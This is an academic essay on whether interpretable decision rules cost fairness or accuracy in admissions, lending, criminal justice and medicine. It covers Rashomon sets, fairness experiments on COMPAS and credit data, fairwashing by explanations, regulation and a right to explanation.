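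An institution can also keep a complex rule and add a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the rule has given its output. *Improving Explanations* points out that this doesn't affect accuracy, since the rule stays the same. For the same reason, it doesn't affect who gets a place, so an institution could explain an unbeatable rule this way without losing any equity. But some of these methods explain the rule through a simpler stand-in, which may behave differently. The theorem would apply to the stand-in only if the institution began ranking people with it.

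This matters for the "different directions" argument because Deepak P and colleagues say in a footnote that interpretability, as they use the word, is often interchangeable with explainability. If so, their conclusion also covers post-hoc explanations, and the theorem does not support that.

A model can even be both very complex and interpretable, at least in some senses of the word. Grote and Buchholz, in *Shaking up the dogma*, describe a neural network that classifies lesions in mammograms by comparing parts of the image with typical examples. It shows the doctor which areas it relied on and how closely they match the examples, and it is almost as accurate as the best models. They acknowledge that this changes the meaning of "interpretable". A doctor can follow the network's reasoning because it resembles their own, even though the network is complex.

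Researchers also disagree on how to measure interpretability. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) mentions one set of criteria that ranked decision trees low, though most people in the field would expect them to rank high. *Learning Optimal Fair Decision Trees* (Jo, Aghaei and colleagues, 2022) proposes counting the fewest parameters a model needs to make one prediction. The paper applies this measure to COMPAS, a widely used dataset on whether offenders in Broward County, Florida, reoffended. A tree with two questions on each path scores 7, a random forest scores 59,126, and logistic regression, a kind of linear score, gets 6. Logistic regression is therefore slightly simpler than the tree by this count, although the theorem covers only the tree.

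Interpretable rules are therefore not always simple in Kleinberg and Mullainathan's sense. But if an institution makes its rule interpretable by sorting people into a few broad classes and scoring each class at its average, some other rule would be more accurate and give group D more places. That is a reason to choose a different kind of interpretable rule or to consider a complex one.

### Many rules that are almost equally accurate

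Even where the theorem applies, the loss may be small. Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that very simple models do about as well as complicated ones on most problems with tabular data and noisy outcomes. Predicting who will repay a loan is a typical case. The data come in a table with a row for each person and a column for each fact, and the outcome is noisy because people with identical records can turn out differently.

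Rudin's argument builds on two ideas from the statistician Leo Breiman. In 2001 he described a conflict between simplicity and accuracy, which he called the Occam dilemma. He also described the Rashomon effect, meaning that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. Rudin argues that the Occam dilemma disappears where the Rashomon effect is strong, because some of the many good models are likely to be simple.

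Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, make this more precise. Write $\hat{L}(f)$ for the error of a model $f$ on the available data and $\hat{f}$ for the model with the lowest error. The Rashomon set contains every model whose error is within a tolerance $\theta$ of the lowest:

$$\hat{R}(\theta) = \{\, f : \hat{L}(f) \le \hat{L}(\hat{f}) + \theta \,\}.$$

Models can be treated as points in a space where similar models are close together. If the Rashomon set is large enough, it contains a ball of some radius $\delta$ around a complex model. If every complex model also has a simple one within a distance $\delta$ of it, the ball must contain a simple model. That model is in the Rashomon set, so it is almost as accurate as the best. Either condition can fail, so the argument gives a reason to look for an accurate simple model but doesn't guarantee finding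 one.

Noise makes the conditions more likely to hold. Because complex models tend to fit the noise, developers restrict themselves to simpler ones, and a larger fraction of those perform nearly as well as the best model in their class. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) reports that this fraction fell in 19 datasets as decision trees and linear models became more complex. Semenova and colleagues found that in all 52 datasets they tried, the lowest error fell at first as they allowed more complex models, then leveled off.

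Rudin saw this in practice from 2007, when her team tried to predict fires and explosions in New York City's manholes. The records were extremely noisy, and complex methods did no better than logistic regression. Because the power company's engineers could understand the logistic regression models, they pointed out problems in the data, which made the predictions more accurate. Grote and Buchholz describe another of her examples, in which three rules based on age and number of past crimes predicted reoffending as accurately as the proprietary COMPAS model that American courts use.

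However, Rudin accepts that problems like recognizing objects in photographs are different because they have almost no noise. A photograph of a chair always shows a chair. Complex neural networks are far ahead on such tasks and on language. Lenders and courts mostly work with data in tables, so her argument applies fairly well to them. It applies less well to the college in the essay example, because judging an essay is a language task.

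None of this refutes the theorem, which guarantees that a better rule exists but not that it is much better. If a simple rule's efficiency is within 0.01 of the highest possible at every admission rate, another rule may still be strictly better, but it can raise efficiency by at most 0.01. The gain in equity has no such limit. For example, if everyone's productivity is between 0.70 and 0.71, every possible rule is within 0.01 of the highest efficiency, including one that ranks everyone in group A ahead of everyone in group D.

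Models with similar accuracy can in fact make very different decisions. When two models give different yes-or-no predictions about someone, exactly one of them is wrong. The fraction of people they disagree about therefore can't exceed the sum of their error rates. If the best model has an error rate of $L$ and the other is within $\epsilon$ of it, they disagree about at most

$$L + (L + \epsilon) = 2L + \epsilon$$

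of the people. Langlade, Ferry and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Sparsity within Rashomon sets*, cite this bound and note how large it can be. If the best model is wrong about a quarter of the people, an equally accurate one could disagree with it about half of them.

That is a danger if a developer takes the first good model that comes along. But Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, argue that developers can often choose a fairer model without losing performance. Searching for such a model has also become easier. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) presents a method for listing the near-best small trees from best to worst, which can also account for fairness. The previous leading method returned every tree within a chosen tolerance of the best, such as 5%, in no particular order.

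A developer who finds a fair and readable tree in this way has usually given up a little accuracy. The strict improvement in the theorem reduces neither accuracy nor fairness, but the tree may be more useful to an institution that needs a readable rule.

### What fair and readable models cost

Experiments on this question mostly measure fairness by a gap between two groups. The gap in acceptance rates, which is zero under demographic parity, is the closest to Kleinberg and Mullainathan's equity. If an institution admits a fraction $r$ of all applicants and group D makes up a fraction $\pi$ of them, then

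$$\text{gap} = r\left(\frac{1 - W}{1 - \pi} - \frac{W}{\pi}\right),$$

where $W$ is equity. For a fixed number of places, raising equity narrows the gap until group D's share of the places matches its share of the applicants. In the running example, with places for a quarter of the applicants, the one-feature rule accepts 45% of group A and 5% of group D. The gap is 40 percentage points, compared with 38 under the three-line rule and 47 under the fully accurate one.

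Jo and colleagues ran one of the first experiments to compare accuracy, fairness and interpretability together. They mention that Wang and colleagues had earlier compared standard models for predicting reoffending and looked at measures such as calibration, but had not tested methods designed to make models fairer. Jo and colleagues used an optimization program to search for the most accurate tree with at most one, two or three questions on each path, while keeping the gap between groups below a chosen cap. They compared these trees with more complex models, including random forests and neural networks, after applying three existing fairness methods to the complex models. They used the COMPAS records, a census dataset for predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000, and a German dataset on credit risk.

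At the same level of disparity, the best complex model was on average 4.2 percentage points more accurate on new cases than the small trees. But the trees consistently reached almost full parity, which the other methods rarely did.

The average covers only the levels of disparity that both kinds of model reached, so it leaves out the region near full parity, which the complex models rarely reached. Jo and colleagues think the trees reached it because of the explicit cap, so a complex model with a similar cap might do the same. A model can also achieve parity in an unhelpful way, by giving everyone the same answer. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's model excludes this by fixing the number of places.

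Some of the 4.2 points may also be due to limited computing power rather than the trees' readability. The program often ran out of time before it found the best tree with three questions on each path. On the census data, Jo and colleagues trained the trees on 2,700 people, while the complex models had about 22,600. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, one method of optimizing trees produced much smaller trees than the usual approach but took up to a hundred times as long.

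Langlade and colleagues studied more directly how simplicity affects fairness. They considered points systems with whole-number weights, which make a yes-or-no prediction by comparing the total with a threshold. Using samples of 500 people, they found the most and least favorable systems for each group among those nearly as accurate as the best. They then repeated this with a limit on the number of nonzero weights.

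The table shows their results for predicting which credit card customers in Taiwan would default. Each entry is the range of attainable gaps, in percentage points, averaged over five samples. A negative gap means the system predicts default more often for women than for men. The best system has an advantage over always predicting the more common outcome, and the first column shows how much of that advantage a system may give up.

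| Advantage given up | At most 15 weights | At most 9 weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −16.0 to 5.9 | No such system |
| 5% | −18.5 to 7.7 | −9.8 to −1.7 |
| 10% | −21.5 to 12.0 | −12.4 to −0.9 |
| 20% | −23.6 to 13.7 | −17.6 to 5.3 |

With 15 weights, a lender giving up only 1% of the advantage could choose between systems that favored women and systems that favored men. With nine weights and a limit of 5% or 10% on that loss, even the system most favorable to women predicted default for them more often than for men. Langlade and colleagues conclude that discrimination against women is unavoidable under those conditions. That seems too strong, because the standard deviation of the most favorable gap across the five samples was about 11 points, and some samples may well have allowed a system with no gap. The results also describe only the people in the samples, not new customers.

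The simpler systems also could not be as unfair. At the 5% limit, the worst gap for women shrank from 18.5 points to 9.8. Giving a developer fewer systems to choose from cannot widen the range, so what matters is how much it narrows and whether it still includes zero. For decision diagrams, which are like decision trees except that branches can rejoin, cutting the number of questions in the diagram from seven to four made hardly any difference. At the 5% limit, the range was −28.0 to 20.0 with seven questions and −27.3 to 19.7 with four.

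The fairness measure also mattered. On census data, every points system with fewer than 20 weights predicted high earnings more often for men than for women, even with a 20% limit. But some simple systems favored women when Langlade and colleagues measured equal opportunity, which tends to agree more closely with accuracy because it counts only correct acceptances.

These results are the best evidence here of a real conflict between simplicity and a measure like equity. They concern points systems, which the theorem doesn't cover, so the conflict must have some other source. A plausible explanation is that a system with few weights uses nearly all of them for accuracy, leaving too few to correct a gap. The conflict also varied with the dataset, the type of model and the measure of fairness, more than we would expect if there were a general law that interpretability reduces fairness.

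### Who gets the readable decision

An institution can use a hybrid model, which applies a few readable rules to the people they fit and a complex model to everyone else. Jabbar Zare and colleagues show one for the COMPAS data. One rule predicts that someone aged 30 or over with no prior crimes will not reoffend, two more rules also use age and prior crimes, and a random forest handles the remaining cases.

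This raises a different question about fairness, because groups that differ in age or criminal history will get readable decisions at different rates. Jabbar Zare and colleagues measure this disparity as the difference in coverage rates between the groups that the readable rules cover most and least often. If the rules cover 70% of one group and 40% of another, the disparity is 30 percentage points. It is zero when the rules cover everyone or no one.

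In tests of four methods on three datasets, disparities were substantial when both parts of the model handled many cases. Some individuals were also treated arbitrarily, because whether they got a readable decision depended on which of several similarly accurate hybrids the developer chose.

Jabbar Zare and colleagues then added a limit on the disparity to the methods that search for the best set of rules. The limit greatly reduced the disparity, with little effect on accuracy or the length of the rules. In several cases, it also improved the usual measures of fairness in the predictions themselves.

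## Whether interpretability serves fairness in other ways

Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorems are about who gets a place. A readable rule might make decisions fairer in ways that the paper's two measures, efficiency and equity, don't capture. It might help inspectors find discrimination, give rejected applicants reasons they can use, or help staff apply it well. Someone who cares about these benefits could reasonably choose a rule that is worse on both measures, but only if a more complex rule couldn't provide the same benefits.

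### Testing a rule without reading it

The computer scientists Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim argued in 2017 that interpretability is most useful when nobody can write down everything a system should do. Fairness is one of their examples. A designer can't list every way a rule might discriminate, but an inspector who can follow how the rule makes its predictions may recognize discrimination.

In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein are less worried about complexity. An inspector can query a complex rule by changing one fact in an applicant's record and seeing whether the score changes, which nobody can do reliably with a human manager. The four also want inspectors to examine three choices that designers make, which Fazelpour lists as the outcome the rule predicts, the features in the data and the goal of the training.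 An inspector can do all this with a complex rule if the company keeps the records and hands them over.

A rule's complexity hardly affects how well an inspector can compare its acceptance rates across groups. With 1,000 applicants from each group, an inspector can estimate the gap in acceptance rates to within about 4.4 percentage points with 95% confidence, whether the rule has two cells or two million. New York City's audits of hiring tools use the same kind of comparison.

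Querying a rule is worse than reading it for finding rare problems. A rule with 40 yes-or-no features and two groups has about 2.2 trillion possible records, so nobody can try them all. Suppose a college's rule rejects everyone from one small school, which produces one applicant in 10,000. A random sample of 2,000 applicants has an 18% chance of including anyone from that school. If the rule is a short list, the inspector can read the line that mentions the school.

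Reading a rule can also mislead an inspector who checks whether it uses race or sex. Many researchers make this check and treat a model that ignores them as fair. *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* (Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues, 2023) explains that ignoring group membership is neither necessary nor sufficient for accepting equal proportions of each group, because other features may reveal the group and because the groups may differ in the outcome. In the running example, with places for a quarter of the applicants, the one-feature rule ignores group but accepts a far larger proportion of group A than of group D. The improved rule uses group, so it would fail this check, yet it slightly narrows the gap.

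### When a regulator should insist on simple models

A regulator may want to control a lender's model as well as inspect it. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, compare two ways to control it. The regulator can set a simple formula that uses a few variables and require the lender to use it. Or it can allow a complex model and check only a summary of it, a linear regression of the model's scores on a few variables. In that case, the regulator dictates the coefficients in the summary, and the lender decides everything the summary leaves out.

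Write $f_L$ for the scores that the lender would like to give, $f_R$ for those that the regulator would like, and $x_S$ for the few variables. A simple formula costs the regulator whatever part of its own ideal the formula can't express. A checked complex model costs it whatever part of the disagreement the summary can't detect. If both policies use the same variables, the regulator should therefore allow the complex model exactly when

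$$\min_{\beta}\, E\big[(f_L - f_R - x_S'\beta)^2\big] \;<\; \min_{\beta}\, E\big[(f_R - x_S'\beta)^2\big].$$

Blattner and colleagues illustrate the choice with a company that oversees a hiring manager. In a made-up numerical example, half of the applicants have a gap in their résumé, unrelated to whether they have a degree. The manager wants to deduct 10 points for a gap, but the company wants to deduct 6 because gaps are more common among women. If the company allows only a formula based on degrees, nobody loses points for a gap, and the average squared error from the company's point of view is $6^2 \times \tfrac14 = 9$. If it allows a complex model and checks only how the model treats degrees, the manager deducts 10 points and the error is $(10-6)^2 \times \tfrac14 = 4$, so the complex model is better. But if the company wanted to deduct only 4 points, the error would be 4 with the simple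 formula and 9 with the complex model, and the company should insist on the formula.

The company could do better still by checking how the model treats gaps, since that is where the two disagree. Blattner and colleagues prove that, in general, the best summary uses the variables that best explain the disagreement, even if other variables describe the model better overall. When the regulator is concerned about a gap in average scores between groups, those are the variables that best predict which group someone belongs to.

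They tested the two policies on about 300,000 credit files of people who opened a credit card in 2012. The complex models used 518 variables, and the simple ones were linear regressions on five. No model used minority status as an input. The table shows the results when the lender approved everyone whose predicted chance of repaying was at least 85%.

| Policy | Gap in approval rates (percentage points) | Average squared error |
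|---|---|---|
| Complex model, no restriction | 4.5 | 0.0934 |
| Simple model, lender's choice | 1.8 | 0.1103 |
| Simple model, regulator's choice | 1.0 | 0.1142 |
| Complex model, summary uses best predictors of repayment | 0.9 | 0.1025 |
| Complex model, summary uses best predictors of minority status | 0.0 | 0.1031 |

As in the running example, the simple models treat the groups more equally than the most accurate model does, but a different complex model is more accurate than the simple ones and treats the groups more equally. In this example, it does so without using group membership.

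The comparison probably favors complex models somewhat. A five-variable regression is a weak example of a readable model, and Rudin would expect a carefully designed one to come closer to the best accuracy. The regulator in this study also has to work out its own ideal model to set the coefficients, which takes the lender's data and similar technical skill. A regulator without these might prefer a simple model that its staff can check by hand.

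### Explanations that make a rule look fair

An institution that keeps a complex model can attach explanations to its decisions. Deck and colleagues reviewed 175 articles on whether this makes decisions fairer, and sorted the claimed benefits into seven types. Some articles claim that explanations help achieve fairness, without specifying which kind or for whom. Others claim that explanations help people measure unfairness, find its source or reduce it. The rest of the claims are about people's judgments of fairness. Deck and colleagues found that many claims were vague, gave no moral basis for the kind of fairness they assumed, or overstated what the methods could do.

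The most serious problem is that an explanation can make an unfair model look fair, which researchers call fairwashing. One common kind of explanation is a simple stand-in that imitates the complex model. Many stand-ins may imitate it about equally well, so a company can publish the one that looks best. Suppose a model accepts 50% of group A and 30% of group D, and the groups are the same size. A stand-in that accepts 40% of each group can still agree with the model about 90% of all applicants. It only has to reject a tenth of group A whom the model accepts, and accept a tenth of group D whom the model rejects. In general, a stand-in that agrees with the model about a fraction $\varphi$ of people can hide a gap of up to

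$$2(1 - \varphi)$$

between two groups of equal size. Even at 95% agreement, it could hide a gap of 10 percentage points.

Deck and colleagues describe two other methods of fairwashing. Some explanation tools work by feeding a model slightly altered records, so a company can build a model that detects artificial records and behaves well only on those. The same trick could fool an inspector who tests a model with invented applicants, so the inspector has good reason to use real records too. A company can also shift a model's reliance from a protected characteristic to correlated features. The characteristic then appears unimportant, although the decisions may barely change.

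A model that is simple enough to read directly avoids the first two problems, because there is no separate explanation to manipulate. This is probably the best argument for simple rules as an aid to inspection. Some manipulation is still possible, because a developer with many equally accurate models can choose the one whose reasoning looks most innocent. An inspector who only wants to know the gap in acceptance rates can measure it from the model's decisions and ignore the explanation. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) cautions that explanation methods that can only query a model can't reliably certify that it is fair.

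Studies of how explanations affect people's sense of fairness have had mixed results. In one that Deck and colleagues quote, people who received a favorable decision tended to consider it fair under almost every style of explanation. In another, explanations made a system seem less fair when they helped people see that its results were biased. An honest explanation of an unfair rule should have this second effect, so an explanation is not good just because it makes people feel better about a decision.

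Researchers have more recently studied whether explanations are equally good for everyone. Jabbar Zare and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Dhaini and colleagues, which found gender differences in methods that show which words most influenced a language model's output. They also cite research on recourse, which is what a rejected person would have to change to be accepted. Suppose a lender's cutoff is 600 points and the rejected applicants average 580 in group A and 520 in group D. The model might make equally few mistakes about both groups, but rejected applicants in group D would need to gain four times as many points on average. Deck and colleagues warn that companies can manipulate explanations of recourse too, and so hide such a difference.

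### A right to an explanation

Explanations may also matter because institutions owe them to the people they judge. The philosopher Vredenburgh, in *The right to explanation*, bases this duty on "informed self-advocacy", which requires people to be able to influence the rules that govern them, plan around those rules, and challenge mistakes. These abilities matter most in institutions that people can't realistically avoid, such as courts, welfare offices and many employers. On this view, if such an institution is opaque, its power over people is neither fair nor legitimate.

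Vredenburgh holds that a right must protect an important interest, protect it better than the alternatives would, and not impose too great a burden. One alternative to an explanation is evidence of wrongdoing. Kyle Behm applied for several low-skilled jobs he was qualified for and didn't get any of them. A friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test. He had been diagnosed with bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Vredenburgh points out that most people with the same evidence but no lawyer in the family wouldn't have known they had grounds to complain. They would have needed to know why the employers thought the test was relevant.

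To keep the cost down, she asks only for the general rules behind a decision and the reasons for them, along with free experts to help people use this information. Her best example is an Australian system for detecting welfare overpayments, which spread a person's annual income evenly over the year. Suppose someone earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost their job and claimed benefits for the other half. The system would treat them as having earned $1,000 every fortnight, including those when they had no income. Once the method became public, people could show that their debts were wrong without knowing anything else about how the system had handled their case.

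This example supports both sides of the argument about simplicity. The rule was simple enough for people to understand and challenge, but it was wrong because it was too simple. It treated everyone with the same annual income alike, regardless of when they had earned it. Kleinberg and Mullainathan object to this kind of lumping together.

*The Right to Explanation* doesn't generally require an institution to decide by a simple rule. The institution can use a complex algorithm and explain it with a simpler one. But when the stakes are high and the decision imposes a harm or withholds something a person is entitled to, the right rules out procedures that people have no chance to understand. For other benefits, a more abstract explanation may be enough.

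The weak point is the simpler algorithm used to explain the real one. If the two agree in 90% of cases, the simpler one gives the wrong result for one person in ten, and those people may have the best reason to complain. Vredenburgh accepts that a simplified account can create an illusion of understanding, but expects free experts to solve most of the difficult cases. That seems optimistic unless the experts can also test the real algorithm.

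Some philosophers doubt that people have a right to an explanation. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that an explanation is usually unnecessary, impossible to get, or worse than other ways of achieving what its supporters want. They also see no good reason to demand more justification for automated decisions than for similar decisions in other areas of policy. They accept that an explanation is sometimes the only way to catch an unjustified decision, but think this happens too rarely to support a general right. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, argues that the kind of explanation people want may be very hard to extract from an automated system.

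These objections are strongest where statistics can reveal the same problems as individual explanations. An audit could show that a personality test screens out people with bipolar disorder unusually often, even if none of them asks for an explanation. But it wouldn't reveal to an individual applicant that the employer had mixed up their file with someone else's. An institution that never gives reasons will find it hard to learn how rare such errors are.

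Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023), in *What we owe to decision-subjects*, base the case against opaque systems on a duty to give proper consideration to the person being judged. This duty may be a better starting point than a right to an explanation, but it doesn't clearly favor simple rules. A college that doesn't read an applicant's essay can explain its rule in one sentence, but the applicant can still complain that the college didn't properly consider them.

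### What the law requires

European and American laws on explanations don't require simple models. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* notes that lawyers disagreed about whether this created a right to an explanation. The Court of Justice of the EU confirmed that it did in the 2025 case of the Austrian phone customer. A company may be able to comply without replacing its complex model, by querying it to find out how different data would have changed the result.

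The EU's AI Act will require developers to make high-risk systems, including those for credit scoring, transparent enough for the institutions that use them to interpret the results. It doesn't prescribe any type of model. The Act also provides for people affected by certain high-risk decisions to receive an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

In the United States, a lender that refuses someone credit must give the "principal reasons". This duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act itself, so it still applies after the 2026 rule that removed disparate impact from the Act's regulation. A lender can use a complex model as long as it can identify the true reasons for each refusal.

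Identifying the reasons for a low score can be hard even when the rule is easy to read. In the running example, the fully accurate rule takes only four lines. Consider an applicant with neither feature. Gaining only one of them, whether the first or the second, would leave their productivity almost at 0, so neither missing feature can be singled out as the reason for the low score. The one-feature rule gives a much clearer reason, namely that the applicant lacks the first feature. But an applicant who responds by acquiring only that feature will move up the ranking while remaining almost completely unproductive. Partly to avoid this problem, Vredenburgh prefers explanations of what causes good outcomes.

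A duty to explain may still push institutions toward simpler models. Fazelpour observes that some models make certain kinds of information easier to provide. For example, methods for measuring the uncertainty of predictions are better established for linear models than for neural networks. An institution that has to report this uncertainty may choose a linear model, although no law requires it to.

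### Accuracy first in medicine

In some settings, insisting on a readable model could lead to deaths. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine should put accuracy first. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and they still aren't sure why lithium stabilizes mood. Patients care more about whether a treatment works than about whether their doctor can explain it. London wrote that "a blanket preference for simpler models is simply a lethal prejudice" unless those models bring some other benefit that outweighs the risk.

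Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023) reply in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* that an accurate model helps patients only if doctors use it well. Experts often reject an algorithm's advice after seeing it make a mistake, especially if they find the algorithm hard to understand. Kleinberg and Mullainathan made a related point in a 2019 article on recommendations, written with Michael Yeomans and Anuj Shah, which concluded that people need to understand algorithms as well as benefit from their accuracy.

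A made-up example shows how much this could matter. A doctor working alone is right 80% of the time, an opaque model 95% and a readable model 92%. If the doctor follows the opaque model in half of all cases and the readable one in nine-tenths, chosen without regard to which of them is right, their overall accuracy is

$$0.5 \times 95\% + 0.5 \times 80\% = 87.5\%, \qquad 0.9 \times 92\% + 0.1 \times 80\% = 90.8\%.$$

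The readable model is better for patients, although it is less accurate. The opaque model would be better if the doctor followed it in more than 72% of cases.

This is consistent with London's argument, since he objects only to preferring simple models without evidence of a compensating benefit. Hatherley and colleagues show that such a benefit is plausible, and point out that there is little evidence that even very accurate systems improve patients' health. They don't show that readable models do better. Research that Fazelpour cites gives some reason for caution. In one study, people lost trust in a prediction when they learned that it came from a simple decision tree. In another, explanations made people rely on a system more and check it less. A hospital would need to compare how doctors and patients do with each model.

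Even if readable models help in medicine, the benefit may not carry over to admissions or lending. A doctor can examine the patient and notice that a model has missed something, but a lender that processes thousands of applications automatically has nobody to make that check, so it benefits much less from a model that is easier to work with.

### When staff and models work together

Fazelpour generalizes the point about doctors. He argues that the value of a model depends on what it measures, who uses it and what happens over time. In his view, a model can therefore lose accuracy to become more interpretable or fairer without society having to make the same trade-off, though many discussions assume it must.

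A model's measured accuracy may differ from the accuracy that matters. For the hospital algorithm described earlier, a model that predicted cost less accurately and illness more accurately would have been fairer and better for the hospital. Measures of interpretability can fail in the same way. Researchers may count a small decision tree as interpretable, but if it doesn't help people understand or challenge decisions, the institution has given up accuracy without any benefit.

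A model's users matter because they and the model can be more accurate together than either is alone. Suppose a doctor sees 80 routine cases and 20 unusual ones, and gets all the routine ones right. One model is right about all the routine cases and 10 of the unusual ones, so it is 90% accurate. Another is right about 66 routine cases and 18 unusual ones, so it is 84% accurate. If the doctor relies on the model only for unusual cases, together they get 90 cases right with the first model and 98 with the second. The doctor has to be able to tell which cases to hand over, and a readable model may make that easier.

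Some effects of changing a model also appear only over time. An update may make a model more accurate overall but less accurate in the cases where its users had learned to trust it. Keeping the model's behavior familiar may prevent mistakes in practice, even though it lowers measured accuracy somewhat. A change that looks fair at first can also do harm later. If a lender approves more people from a disadvantaged group who then can't repay, their credit records get worse and they may lose other opportunities.

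Fazelpour thinks this also casts doubt on the claim in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* that algorithms let us "precisely quantify" the trade-offs between society's goals. We can calculate precise figures for an algorithm's accuracy and for the groups it selects, but if staff override some of its decisions, the final results may be quite different. He adds that vagueness can be useful, because a committee whose members disagree about what makes an applicant good can leave "good" undefined and settle individual cases by discussion, whereas an algorithm needs one definition from the start.

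Fazelpour's argument limits what institutions can infer from the first theorem. Strict improvement compares two rules as if the institution followed each one exactly. The gains can be small, as they are in the running example. If staff found the improved rule harder to use, or distrusted it because it treats the groups differently, a few bad overrides could cancel those gains. But the argument doesn't favor simple rules in general, since staff could also override a simple rule badly. Fazelpour gives reasons to test the whole system but doesn't predict which rule would do better.

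### Unequal access to readable decisions

If readable decisions are valuable, it matters who gets them. Jabbar Zare and colleagues measured how unequally hybrid models distribute them. For each dataset, they trained about 10,000 models with each of four methods by repeatedly resampling the data, then kept the models that were nearly as accurate as a reference model.

In several cases, the readable rules covered nearly everyone in one group and almost nobody in another, a difference close to the maximum of 100 percentage points. One of the methods generally gave readable predictions to Black defendants in the COMPAS data less often than to other defendants.

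The differences were usually largest when the readable rules handled between a quarter and three-quarters of the cases. With the strictest accuracy requirement, this pattern appeared in six to eight of the nine combinations of dataset and personal characteristic, depending on the method. Part of the reason is arithmetic. If the rules cover a fraction $c$ of all people, and there are two groups of equal size, the difference in coverage can't exceed

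$$\min(2c,\; 2 - 2c).$$

The difference can be at most 20 points with 10% coverage but can reach 100 points with 50% coverage. An institution that introduces readable decisions gradually may therefore go through a period when access to them is very unequal.

The limit on this difference could also make the predictions noticeably fairer. For one method on the COMPAS data, Jabbar Zare and colleagues lowered the permitted difference between men and women from 25 points to 5. Among the models that relied most on readable rules, the average gap in acceptance rates fell from about 22 points to 16. But the limit did little to make the treatment of individuals less arbitrary.

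People who get fewer readable decisions are not obviously worse off. The measure counts a readable decision as a benefit even when it is unfavorable, as when one of the COMPAS rules predicts that people aged 24 to 30 with more than five earlier crimes will reoffend. Readable rules also use fewer facts. Someone covered by such a rule can see why they received a bad prediction, but the rule may leave out what sets them apart from others in the same category. The complex model is more likely to use that fact, but if it doesn't, the person is less likely to find out.
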